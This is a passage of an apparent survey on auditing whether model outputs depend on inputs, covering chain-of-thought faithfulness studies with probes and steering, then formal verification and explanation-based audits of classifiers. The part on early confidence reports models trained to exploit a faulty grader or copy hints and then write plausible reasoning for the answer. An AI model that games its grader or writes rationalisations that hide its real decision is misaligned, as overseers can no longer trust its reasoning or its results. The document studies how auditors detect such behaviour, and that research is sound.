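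To allow for this, Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. The smallest Qwen3 models then followed the edit 39% to 44% of the time, and the rate still rose with size among the more capable models. Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their steps even when correctness is held fixed. But a model that gets the early swaps right may still get later ones wrong, and so fail to reach the arrangement the edit implies. The remaining trend could therefore partly reflect differences in ability.

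Models can follow written steps even when they don't need them. The assistant version of Qwen3-14B failed to follow the edit in about seven of 1,800 problems. Even if all seven were among the 300 problems with only two swaps, it still followed the edit in about 98% of those. But it solved 58% of two-swap problems when it had to answer without steps, so on many of them it must have followed a false step even though it could have found the right answer unaided.

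### Planted errors in easy and hard tasks

On ordinary questions, models follow planted errors less often. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one or reversed a conclusion. The table shows how often the model carried the error through to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

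| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harder reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through more often on tasks that were harder for the model. The same pattern appears within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. For Gemma, 7.5% of errors carried through in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

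Only GSM8K received numerical errors, so comparing it with the other two sets does not separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of the kind of error. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. Verbal errors in GSM8K spread 6.5% of the time, so neither kind spreads often there. Numerical errors in a BBH task of long arithmetic spread 64.5% of the time. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the model could explain. The kind of error still mattered on the long arithmetic task, where verbal errors spread only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than numerical ones.

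The figures for BBH are probably too high. Two people checked a sample by hand and found that some answers counted as wrong were right. In a random part of that sample, they put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% using the study's own labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill doesn't fit the pattern. It had the lowest accuracy of the three models on two of the sets but carried through the fewest errors on MMLU and BBH. Jia and Mu attribute this to training for reasoning, which may teach a model to check its steps. For this model, they also kept only the longer answers, so its rates are hard to compare with those of the other models.

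Jia and Mu call reasoning "decorative" when planted errors don't affect the answer. The test doesn't support that claim, because the model can still see the question and writes more steps after the error. If the planted error changes a 2 to a 7, and the model corrects it in the next line and calculates from there, the answer may depend entirely on the later lines. The test shows only that an error in one step doesn't change the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning as a whole, the auditor has to replace all of it.

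That a model often follows errors in its written reasoning is also poor evidence that it reasons well. A person who calculates from a miscopied figure is depending on her notes, but she would be a better mathematician if she noticed the mistake. Xin notes that in earlier work, where larger models recovered more often from errors in mathematics, the question usually still contained the correct figures. To recover in the box-swap task, by contrast, a model would have had to redo every swap from the start.

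### Reading an answer from the activations

Researchers train probes on a model's activations to detect what was already settled before it began to write, which text edits cannot show. Cox and colleagues trained probes on five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters for four yes-or-no tasks, using 500 training and 500 test questions per task. They also replaced the models' reasoning with dots or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models, except in the last column, which gives the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned first.

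| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by false reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% | −0.2 |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% | 9.7 |

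On the two tasks where the models gained little from reasoning, the probes were almost perfect, which suggests that the models settled many of these answers early.

Models rarely needed their written reasoning to answer the anachronism questions, such as whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have owned an iPhone, but false reasoning still changed more than half of their answers. An auditor who ran only the dots test would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

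A probe may accurately predict a model's answer from activations before the reasoning even if the model has not yet decided. Those activations contain information about the question, which may largely determine the answer. If a model is right 95% of the time, for example, a probe that learned to recognise the right answer from the question would predict the model's answer about 95% of the time, however the model reached it.

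Mendi and Bent therefore compared their probe with a predictor that saw only the text. Before the reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.664 and the text-only predictor had 0.631, so the activations revealed little more than the conversation did. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. They conclude that the model made its decision while reasoning. When they trained a version of the model to answer directly, a probe at the same early position reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one. The probe result from after the reasoning is weaker evidence, because the model has already written its argument by then and the probe may just be detecting that argument.

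Other ways of reading activations can fail without warning. In Jo's study of the car-wash question, the reading tool was a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. When asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the tool was right in only 2 of 16 cases, even after the model had started to write its recommendation. It was right in 11 when asked whether the model was going to recommend walking or driving. A negative reading is therefore weak evidence unless the same wording has worked on a case where the answer is known. The tool also answered "drive" for 83% of unrelated texts, so a reading of "walk" is more informative than a reading of "drive".

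### Steering the activations

Steering tests whether the direction found by a probe affects the answer. Suppose activations were two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before "yes" answers and (1, 1) before "no" answers. The difference, (2, 0), is the direction that separates the two groups. A researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, and counts how many answers change from "no" to "yes". As a control, she adds a vector of the same length at right angles to the first, such as (0, 2).

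The control with random directions is necessary because any large change to the activations can damage the model. A model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions will change about half of its answers. Cox and colleagues found that steering along random directions changed up to about 50% of answers. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers in every case, by the widest margin in the two largest models.

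Steering still often damaged the reasoning. An automated judge classified 200 randomly chosen cases where steering had made the answer wrong. In 108, the reasoning contained false statements and the conclusion didn't follow from them. In 47, the model invented facts that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In 40, its statements were true but it drew the wrong conclusion.

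Cox and colleagues take the last kind as a sign that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they steered the model at every word it wrote, including the answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards "yes". They acknowledge this and suggest a future test that stops the steering before the answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied the same methods to a model's decision whether to call an outside tool, such as a search function. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Probes predicted the decision before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. This early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time. The researchers did not report a comparison with predictions from the text alone, which matters because a user's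 request often makes clear whether any of the available tools fits.

Steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, according to the paper's summary. At the strongest setting, with the models reasoning first, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation for the changes. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume. The model normally wrote that it could not play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it wrote an argument that setting the volume to 100 was the right action.

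Esakkiraja and colleagues describe such reasoning as a rationalisation of a decision already made, but one of their own results is partial evidence against this. The strongest steering changed 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first, but only 18% to 29% when it answered directly. Steering may have biased the reasoning, which then led to the new decision. It may also have had a larger effect simply because the researchers applied it throughout a longer text.

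A direction in a model's activations can predict its behaviour well even if steering along that direction has no effect. Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted with 86% accuracy whether Gemma would carry an error through. Steering along a single direction did not change the model's behaviour at any strength they tried. Steering along eight directions at once changed its behaviour in 14 of 57 cases where it had followed the error. A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that the model had not settled on its answer before writing its reasoning, because the researcher may have picked the wrong direction or layer.

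Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed information instead of adding it. They split a model's activations into thousands of learned features, treated these as concepts, and identified the concepts active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing these shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing other active ones. Overlap between the two sets of active concepts poorly predicted the size of this effect, and some important concepts never appeared in the written reasoning. However, the main test removes concepts from a run in which the model writes no reasoning. It therefore shows that the same concepts support the answer with and without reasoning, but not that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

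### Long reasoning after an early answer

Reasoning models may write thousands of words, and an answer could become settled at any point. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways. They used a probe to read the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had a second language model report which answer, if any, the text so far indicated.

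The tests used MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before the reader of the text could tell the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved together.

The summary measure is the rate at which the reader's accuracy rises over the course of the reasoning, minus the rate for the probe. If the probe goes from 80% to 100% and the reader from 20% to 100%, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and the difference is 0.6. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

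The measured difference can be near zero even when the probe can read more than the text reveals. If the probe rose from 50% to 100% and the reader from 20% to 70%, the measure would be zero although the probe was always 30 points ahead. The researchers also told the reader to give no answer until the text indicated one, so part of its delay on easy questions occurs because the model lists all four options before choosing.

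Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. Of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, 215 met a strict criterion for this: a probe predicting the model's answer was at least 90% confident throughout. On one question about Python, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. An auditor who stopped at the 90% prediction would have recorded the wrong answer as settled.

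Visible changes of mind also seem to reflect uncertainty in the model. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of steps in the confident responses and 4.5% in the rest. But neither these steps nor shifts in the probe's reading consistently came first, so it is unclear which causes which.

Ending the reasoning early gives a rough measure of how much the rest contributes. When researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions as soon as a probe predicting its answer was 95% confident, and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and generated 68% less text. For most of these questions, the later reasoning made little difference to whether the answer was right, though it may have served as a check that found no error.

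### Early confidence as a sign of a shortcut

If a question is too hard to answer at sight, early confidence is suspicious. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use it to detect models that take an answer from a shortcut and then write plausible reasoning for it. They created three such situations with mathematics and programming questions:

- The prompt stated that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer, which was the correct one.
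- In training, the correct answer to each mathematics question was also its number in the list, and the model learned to copy it.
- In training, the automatic grader had a fault, such as accepting any number divisible by 5, and the model learned to exploit it.

The researchers counted a response as a shortcut if the answer passed with the hint or the fault present and failed once they removed it. This is a replacement test with correctness as the output. It can mislabel responses if the model samples its answers. For example, a model that ignores the hint and solves a question half the time will, on average, be right with the hint and wrong without it in a quarter of paired runs. The test also misses cases where a model copies the hint on a question it could have solved without it.

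To measure confidence, the researchers stop the reasoning after each step, prompt for the answer and compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for what comes next. Lower entropy means higher confidence. If the model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives each option 25%, the entropy is 1.39. The score for a whole response is the area under the curve of confidence against progress through the reasoning, so a model that is confident from the first step scores higher than one that becomes confident gradually.

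For Qwen2.5-3B, this score separated shortcuts from genuine solutions with an AUC of 0.78 to about 0.9 in mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 in programming. Another method, which samples many answers at each step, did about as well on most of these tests but took more than ten times as long. Asking the model whether its answer would pass did worse than chance in mathematics, with an AUC between 0.28 and 0.47.

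To interpret the score, an auditor has to consider how hard the question is for the model. DeepSeek-R1 was confident from the start on hundreds of MMLU questions, presumably because it knew the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested hard mathematics questions, which excludes many cases where early confidence doesn't come from a hint. An auditor with a mixed set of questions would have to check each flagged response by removing the suspected hint, which requires knowing what the hint might be.

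### When a task needs written steps

The studies disagree less when we account for what the models could do without written reasoning. No model could track four swaps without writing, and on that task the models' answers followed the written steps. DeepSeek-R1 could not answer most GPQA-Diamond questions immediately, and its answer became readable only as the text progressed. On MMLU and on questions about anachronisms, models often had an answer from the beginning.

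This also explains how larger models can seem both more and less dependent on their reasoning. A larger model can do more without writing, so it will need its reasoning less on a fixed set of easy questions, as Lanham and colleagues found. On a task that no model can do without written steps, a larger model makes fewer mistakes in the steps, and its answers follow them more closely. In the Qwen3 series, accuracy on two swaps without written steps rose from 9% to 58% as model size increased. If later models can do long sequences of swaps without written steps, the box-swap result may not hold for them.

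Knowing whether a model needs its reasoning isn't enough to predict whether false reasoning will mislead it. Models followed false reasoning on anachronisms and on problems with two swaps, even though they often didn't need any reasoning to answer those. In school mathematics, they resisted nearly all planted errors. The design of the tests may explain much of this difference. Cox and colleagues replaced the whole argument and asked for the answer immediately. The box-swap task let the model continue, but only in a fixed format that didn't allow it to revise earlier steps. Jia and Mu altered one step and let the model write freely, so it could recover from the error. This explanation is a guess, because no study has varied these conditions on the same questions.

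For a particular model and task, an auditor can start by measuring accuracy without written reasoning. If it is close to chance, the correct answers the model gives with written reasoning very probably depend on that reasoning. If it is high, she has to replace the reasoning with a complete argument for another answer, then compare the result with what happens when she substitutes neutral text of the same length and when she reruns the original.

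Most of the evidence comes from small open models. The box-swap study tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning mode. Jia and Mu used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When Cox and colleagues tried a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, their probes performed much worse on three of the four tasks and steering had almost no effect. They suggest that such models decide more during the reasoning, but Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict reasoning models' tool decisions early, including those of GPT-OSS 20B. The two large models in *Reasoning Theater* date from 2025 and answered only multiple-choice questions.

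An auditor with only black-box access can add a cue to the question or ask for an answer without reasoning, but she can't run the other tests. Probes and steering require access to the model's activations, and even planting an error requires permission to edit the model's reasoning.

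## Proving that an output does not depend on an input

An auditor who sees the same output for every input she tries can only put an upper limit on how common exceptions are, however many inputs she tries. With white-box access, she can sometimes prove that there are none within a stated range of inputs.

### Sufficient sets and redundant features

Let S be a set of features, and let (x_S, z_rest) be the input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. S is locally sufficient for x if

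f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every admissible z.

S is globally sufficient if this also holds for every x. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is locally redundant for x if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set for x, and globally redundant if it is locally redundant for every x. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is globally redundant exactly when changing it alone never changes the output, which means the model is invariant to it.

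The table applies these definitions to the three loan models.

| Model and applicant | Minimal set for this applicant | Minimal set for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A, anyone | empty | empty |
| B, anyone | postcode | postcode |
| C, income 50, debt 10 | income and debt | income and debt |
| C, income 90, debt 10 | income | income and debt |

Model C approves an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10. It would refuse her if her debt were 30 or more at the same income, or if her income were 30 or less at the same debt. Both features are therefore needed to guarantee her approval, and postcode is redundant. Model C approves another applicant, whose income is 90, at any admissible debt, so debt is redundant for that applicant but not globally.

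If the empty set is globally sufficient, no feature has to stay fixed, so the condition becomes f(z) = f(x) for every x and z, which means the output is constant. Proving that the empty set is sufficient for one applicant is enough, because every other admissible input then gets the same output.

One input can have many minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a lender approves anyone who passes at least ten of twenty checks. For an applicant who passes all twenty, any ten are sufficient, which gives 184,756 minimal sets. But Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set. For this lender, that set contains all twenty checks, because each one decides the outcome for some applicant. The proof assumes that every combination of feature values is admissible. If a lender receives both monthly and annual income and the two always agree, either can replace the other,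 so there can be two minimal sets.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm for finding a minimal set uses a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a model's outputs over a whole range of inputs. For a single applicant, it works as follows:

1. Start with all features fixed at the applicant's values.
2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether the output can change if this feature and all those already freed take any permitted values.
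3. If the output can't change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

For Model C and the applicant with income 50 and debt 10, the auditor might start with postcode. The verifier proves that changing the postcode can't change the output, so she frees it. When she tries to free debt, the verifier returns a counterexample, such as a debt of 35, so she keeps debt fixed. She keeps income fixed for the same reason.

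The result can depend on the order in which the auditor tests the inputs. For example, suppose the lender refuses anyone with at least one of twenty warning flags, and an applicant has two. The auditor can free whichever flag she tests first, because the verifier will confirm that the other still guarantees a refusal. She then has to keep the other flag. This does not show that the first flag is irrelevant, since she would have kept it if she had tested it second.

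In the global version, the verifier looks for two inputs that agree on all the fixed features but receive different outputs. The order no longer matters, because there is only one minimal set.

An auditor who only wants to know whether the output is constant can skip the loop. She runs the model on any one input and uses the verifier to check whether any other permitted input produces a different output. To test whether the output depends on a single feature, she checks whether two inputs that differ only in that feature can produce different outputs.

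### What the verifier proves

A simple verifier works with ranges instead of single values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. Suppose the second and third features stay fixed and the first can take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden unit adds twice the first feature, twice the second and the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives a score of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so the first feature can't change the class.

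If the ranges overlap, the verifier hasn't proved anything, because this method tends to make them too wide. The verifier can then split the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative (off) and otherwise pass it on unchanged (on). According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), most modern verifiers fix one such unit as on or off, recompute the ranges, and discard any case that can't produce the unwanted output. If k units could be either on or off, there can be up to 2^k cases.

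The proof applies only to inputs in the permitted range, but it covers all of them, including values nobody would think to test. Suppose the auditor of Model C lets income vary between 45 and 55 and debt between 5 and 15. Income minus debt is then at least 30, so Model C approves every applicant in the range and the empty set is sufficient. If she reported this without the range, a reader would think that Model C approves everyone.

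Such narrow ranges are common in work on images. In two of the three image experiments in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, each free pixel could change by at most 0.01, and in the third by at most 0.001. A proof of this kind shows that small changes to the free pixels can't change the class, but covering those pixels up could still change it.

These proofs also cover only the chosen class, so the model's scores may still vary. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the auditor has to keep that feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain features that she could have freed. A feature's presence in the set therefore proves dependence only if the verifier found a counterexample.

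### Why the problem is hard

Deciding whether a model's output is constant can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some combination of true and false values makes it true. Suppose a lender asks applicants yes-or-no questions. It approves an applicant if her answers satisfy a complicated formula and she also answers yes to one unrelated question, and it refuses everyone else. Anyone who answers no to the unrelated question is refused, so the output is constant exactly when no set of answers satisfies the formula. A method that could quickly decide whether such models are constant could therefore also quickly decide whether any formula is satisfiable.

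Neural networks have the same problem because they can compute formulas. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the ReLU expression max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "and". The expression 1 − a computes "not", and any formula can be built from these two operations.

NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which a "no" answer has such a proof. Whether a network's output is constant is a coNP problem, because two inputs with different outputs prove that it is not. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Satisfiability is the best-known NP-complete problem. If any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input's size,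 then P would equal NP and every problem in both classes would have such an algorithm.

Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard several questions are to answer for models with yes-or-no features. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time, and the other entries name the complexity class for which the question is complete. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

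| Question | Decision tree: local, global | Perceptron: local, global | Neural network: local, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | fast, fast | fast, coNP | coNP, coNP |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP, fast | fast, coNP | Σ₂ᵖ, coNP |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP, fast | coNP, coNP | Π₂ᵖ, coNP |

Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ contain problems that are probably hard even with a perfect verifier. For a single input to a neural network, there may be a huge number of candidate sets, and checking each one is coNP-complete. Over all inputs there is only one minimal set, so it can be found with one verifier call per feature. For trees and networks, the global questions about small sets and redundancy are therefore easier than the local ones.

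An auditor can check whether a set of features is globally sufficient for a decision tree by comparing pairs of endpoints. The set is not sufficient if inputs that agree on all of its features can reach two endpoints with different outputs.

The perceptron entries are hard even though anyone can read a perceptron's weights, because an input with a nonzero weight can still be redundant. Suppose a lender gives 6, 10 and 15 points for passing three checks and 1 point for a fourth, and approves applicants with at least 30 points. The fourth check matters only if the other three can add up to exactly 29. Their possible totals are 0, 6, 10, 15, 16, 21, 25 and 31, so the fourth check never changes the decision. With a threshold of 26, it would decide the outcome for an applicant with 25 points from the first three.

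Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. In practice, it is hard only if the weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can quickly list every total that the checks can produce. It is also easy to tell whether a perceptron always gives the same output, by comparing its lowest and highest possible totals with the threshold.

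For perceptrons and neural networks, it is harder still to find the exact share of inputs that keep the same output when some features stay fixed. This problem is complete for #P, a class of counting problems. But an auditor can easily estimate the share with a replacement test.

*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies a related question: which conditions must every input with a given output meet? For Model B, living in the north is such a condition for approval. Checking a proposed condition is fast for perceptrons and decision diagrams but coNP-complete for neural networks. This check can also reveal a constant output. If a contradictory condition, such as living in both the north and the south, is necessary for approval, the model never approves anyone.

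### Hard does not mean exponential

Neither NP-completeness nor coNP-completeness implies that the hard cases require exponential time, although papers in this field often make that claim. The claim usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero.

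OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c > 0, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps when n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

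Whether P equals NP remains open, as Fortnow (2026) notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland*. The completeness results in the table therefore stand, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the hard entries would still prove that P equals NP.

Claims that exponential time is necessary need more support. For example, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for a certain kind of network, and infers that "worst-case exponential complexity is unavoidable". The proof shows only that, under standard assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial number of verifier calls is enough in the worst case. The number needed could still grow more slowly than an exponential.

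The refutation doesn't make these problems easy either. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for subset-sum, whose best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Neural networks pose a similar difficulty because the translation has to represent their internal units as well as the input features.

Verifiers will not get faster in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects the algorithm will never beat the methods practical satisfiability solvers already use.

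### How far verification reaches

In 2025, provable explanations were feasible for image classifiers with up to a few million weights. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the standard algorithm by merging network units that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges that include everything the original could output, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network yields a counterexample, the algorithm tries it on the original. If the counterexample fails there, the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again.

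The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of its small network, with only the third feature fixed. After merging all three hidden units, the scores for the two classes range from 4 to 28 and from 17 to 59. These ranges overlap, so they do not establish whether the third feature alone is sufficient. Merging only two of the units gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which do not overlap, and this proves that it is.

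The next table gives the average time per image to find a minimal sufficient set. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes in the paper.

| Images | Weights | Permitted change per pixel | Time, original network | Time, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.4 million | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
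| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.6 million | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Even with merging, one traffic sign took almost three hours. The explanations were also large. When the researchers stopped the search on each digit image after 100 seconds, an average of 204 of the 784 pixels were still in the set, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm.

Faster methods that rely on sampling gave unreliable answers. Anchors, a popular method, took about a second or less per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 3% of the objects and 17% of the traffic signs. Another method, SIS, did worse on all three.

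Verification is easier if the model has a simple structure. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that run each feature through its own small network and add up the results. The verifier can examine each network separately to find how far its feature could lower the total score. Suppose an applicant's score is 10 points above the threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 2, 3, 4 and 9 points. Changing the first three could lower the score by at most 9 points in total, so fixing the fourth is enough to keep the score above the threshold. An algorithm that let the fourth feature vary first would have to fix the other three, because only 1 point of margin would remain.

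Once the features are in order, the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient set by repeatedly halving the list, so the number of checks on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The table compares this algorithm with the standard one, using the better of two feature orders the researchers tried.

| Data set | Features in the set: new, standard | Time: new, standard |
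|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0, 16.3 | 36 s, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8, 3.8 | 133 s, 408 s |
| HELOC | 5.6, 9.5 | 318 s, 250 s |

The new method always finds a set of the smallest possible size, although it took longer on HELOC. When the researchers replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the search took only 5 to 7 seconds. But just 31% of the resulting sets on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC were sufficient, because sampling can miss a narrow peak or dip in a feature's effect.

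Additive models can't represent interactions between features, which often makes them less accurate. Refaeli and colleagues show that allowing interactions among even a small, fixed number of features makes finding the smallest sufficient set as hard as for general networks. They give efficient methods for two cases: when the model has few overlapping interactions, and when sufficiency is defined more strictly, so that a shared free feature can take a different value in each part of the model.

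For example, suppose a model adds two parts that share one yes-or-no feature. When the feature is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the feature has no effect. Under the stricter definition, the feature could be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second, giving a total of −4, so the method would not free the feature. The method can therefore reject a sufficient set, though it never certifies an insufficient one.

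Elsaleh and colleagues save time by reusing work between related questions. If a combination of on and off units is impossible for one range of inputs, it is also impossible for any range within it, so the verifier need not check it again. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster on three tasks, including the search for minimal sufficient sets.

Despite such gains, verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the studies of written reasoning, has about 160,000 times as many parameters as the largest image network in the table above.

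Model size matters less when the output is independent of the input for a simple reason. If a feature has no path to the output, or every path multiplies it by zero, a short argument from the code proves invariance for a model of any size. The faulty attention step in the cell model is only a partial example, because it blocks one path from the compound to the output and an auditor would have to rule out all the others.

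## Checking a model through explanations its owner supplies

Formal proof usually requires the model's weights, which many owners keep secret. A regulator or consumer group may only be able to send queries and receive decisions, sometimes with an explanation for each. Truthful explanations can shorten an audit considerably, but an outsider often has no good way to check whether they are truthful.

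### Whether explanations save queries

In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues ask whether explanations let an auditor find out with fewer queries whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The auditor knows the type of model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, and agrees on an explanation method with the owner beforehand. In each round she picks an input, receives the model's decision and an explanation of it, and chooses whether to stop.

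Let s be the share of responsive pairs among all pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. The auditor must always answer "not sensitive" if s is 0. If s is above ε, she must answer "sensitive" with probability at least 1 − δ. She may give either answer if s is between 0 and ε.

Without explanations, she can test random pairs, and she needs about 300 of them when ε is 1% and δ is 5%, as in the replacement test. The table compares this with the paper's results for three kinds of explanation, where d is the number of features and C is a constant that depends on d.

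| Model | Explanation | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | none | about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs |
| Linear | counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear | anchor | proportional to d × log(2C/ε) |
| Decision tree | path through the tree | proportional to the number of nodes |

### One counterfactual for a linear model

A linear model approves an applicant x if the weighted sum w·x exceeds a threshold t. The boundary between approval and refusal is flat, so the shortest way across it is at right angles, which is the direction of the weights. The closest counterfactual x′ therefore lies just beyond the point where

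x′ − x = [(t − w·x) / ‖w‖²] × w.

If a feature has a weight of zero, the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. If the weight isn't zero, the counterfactual changes the feature.

Suppose a lender uses income, debt and a location score that runs from 0 in the far south to 1 in the far north. The auditor submits an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 35 and a location of 0.2, and the lender refuses. If the lender uses Model C, which requires income minus debt to exceed 20, the counterfactual is just beyond an income of 52.5 and a debt of 32.5. Income rises by 2.5, debt falls by 2.5 and location doesn't change, so the auditor can conclude that location never affects the decision.

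A second lender adds ten times the location score to income minus debt and uses the same threshold. The applicant now has 17 points and needs more than 20. The squared length of the weights (1, −1, 10) is 102, so the counterfactual changes each feature by 3/102 of its weight. Income rises by about 0.03, debt falls by the same amount, and location rises by about 0.29. The counterfactual changes the location score, so the decision depends on location.

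The first answer establishes independence for every possible applicant from a single query. This works because the owner has already searched for the closest counterfactual and the auditor knows that the model is linear. She learns the ratios between the weights but doesn't need the threshold.

The method can fail if a feature has only a few possible values. Suppose the second lender records location as either 0 or 1, and an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 35 has a location of 0. Changing the location alone raises her score from 15 to 25, and no other counterfactual is as close. An auditor checking whether income matters would see that this counterfactual leaves income unchanged and wrongly conclude that income has no effect.

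Nonlinear models cause the same problem. If a lender refuses all southern applicants and approves northern ones with an income above 40, the closest counterfactual for a southern applicant who earns 60 may change only her location, even though the model also uses income. Even so, any true counterfactual proves that the output depends on the features it changes, taken together. If the owner truthfully reports that no counterfactual exists within the permitted range, the output is constant over that range.

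### Anchors and decision paths

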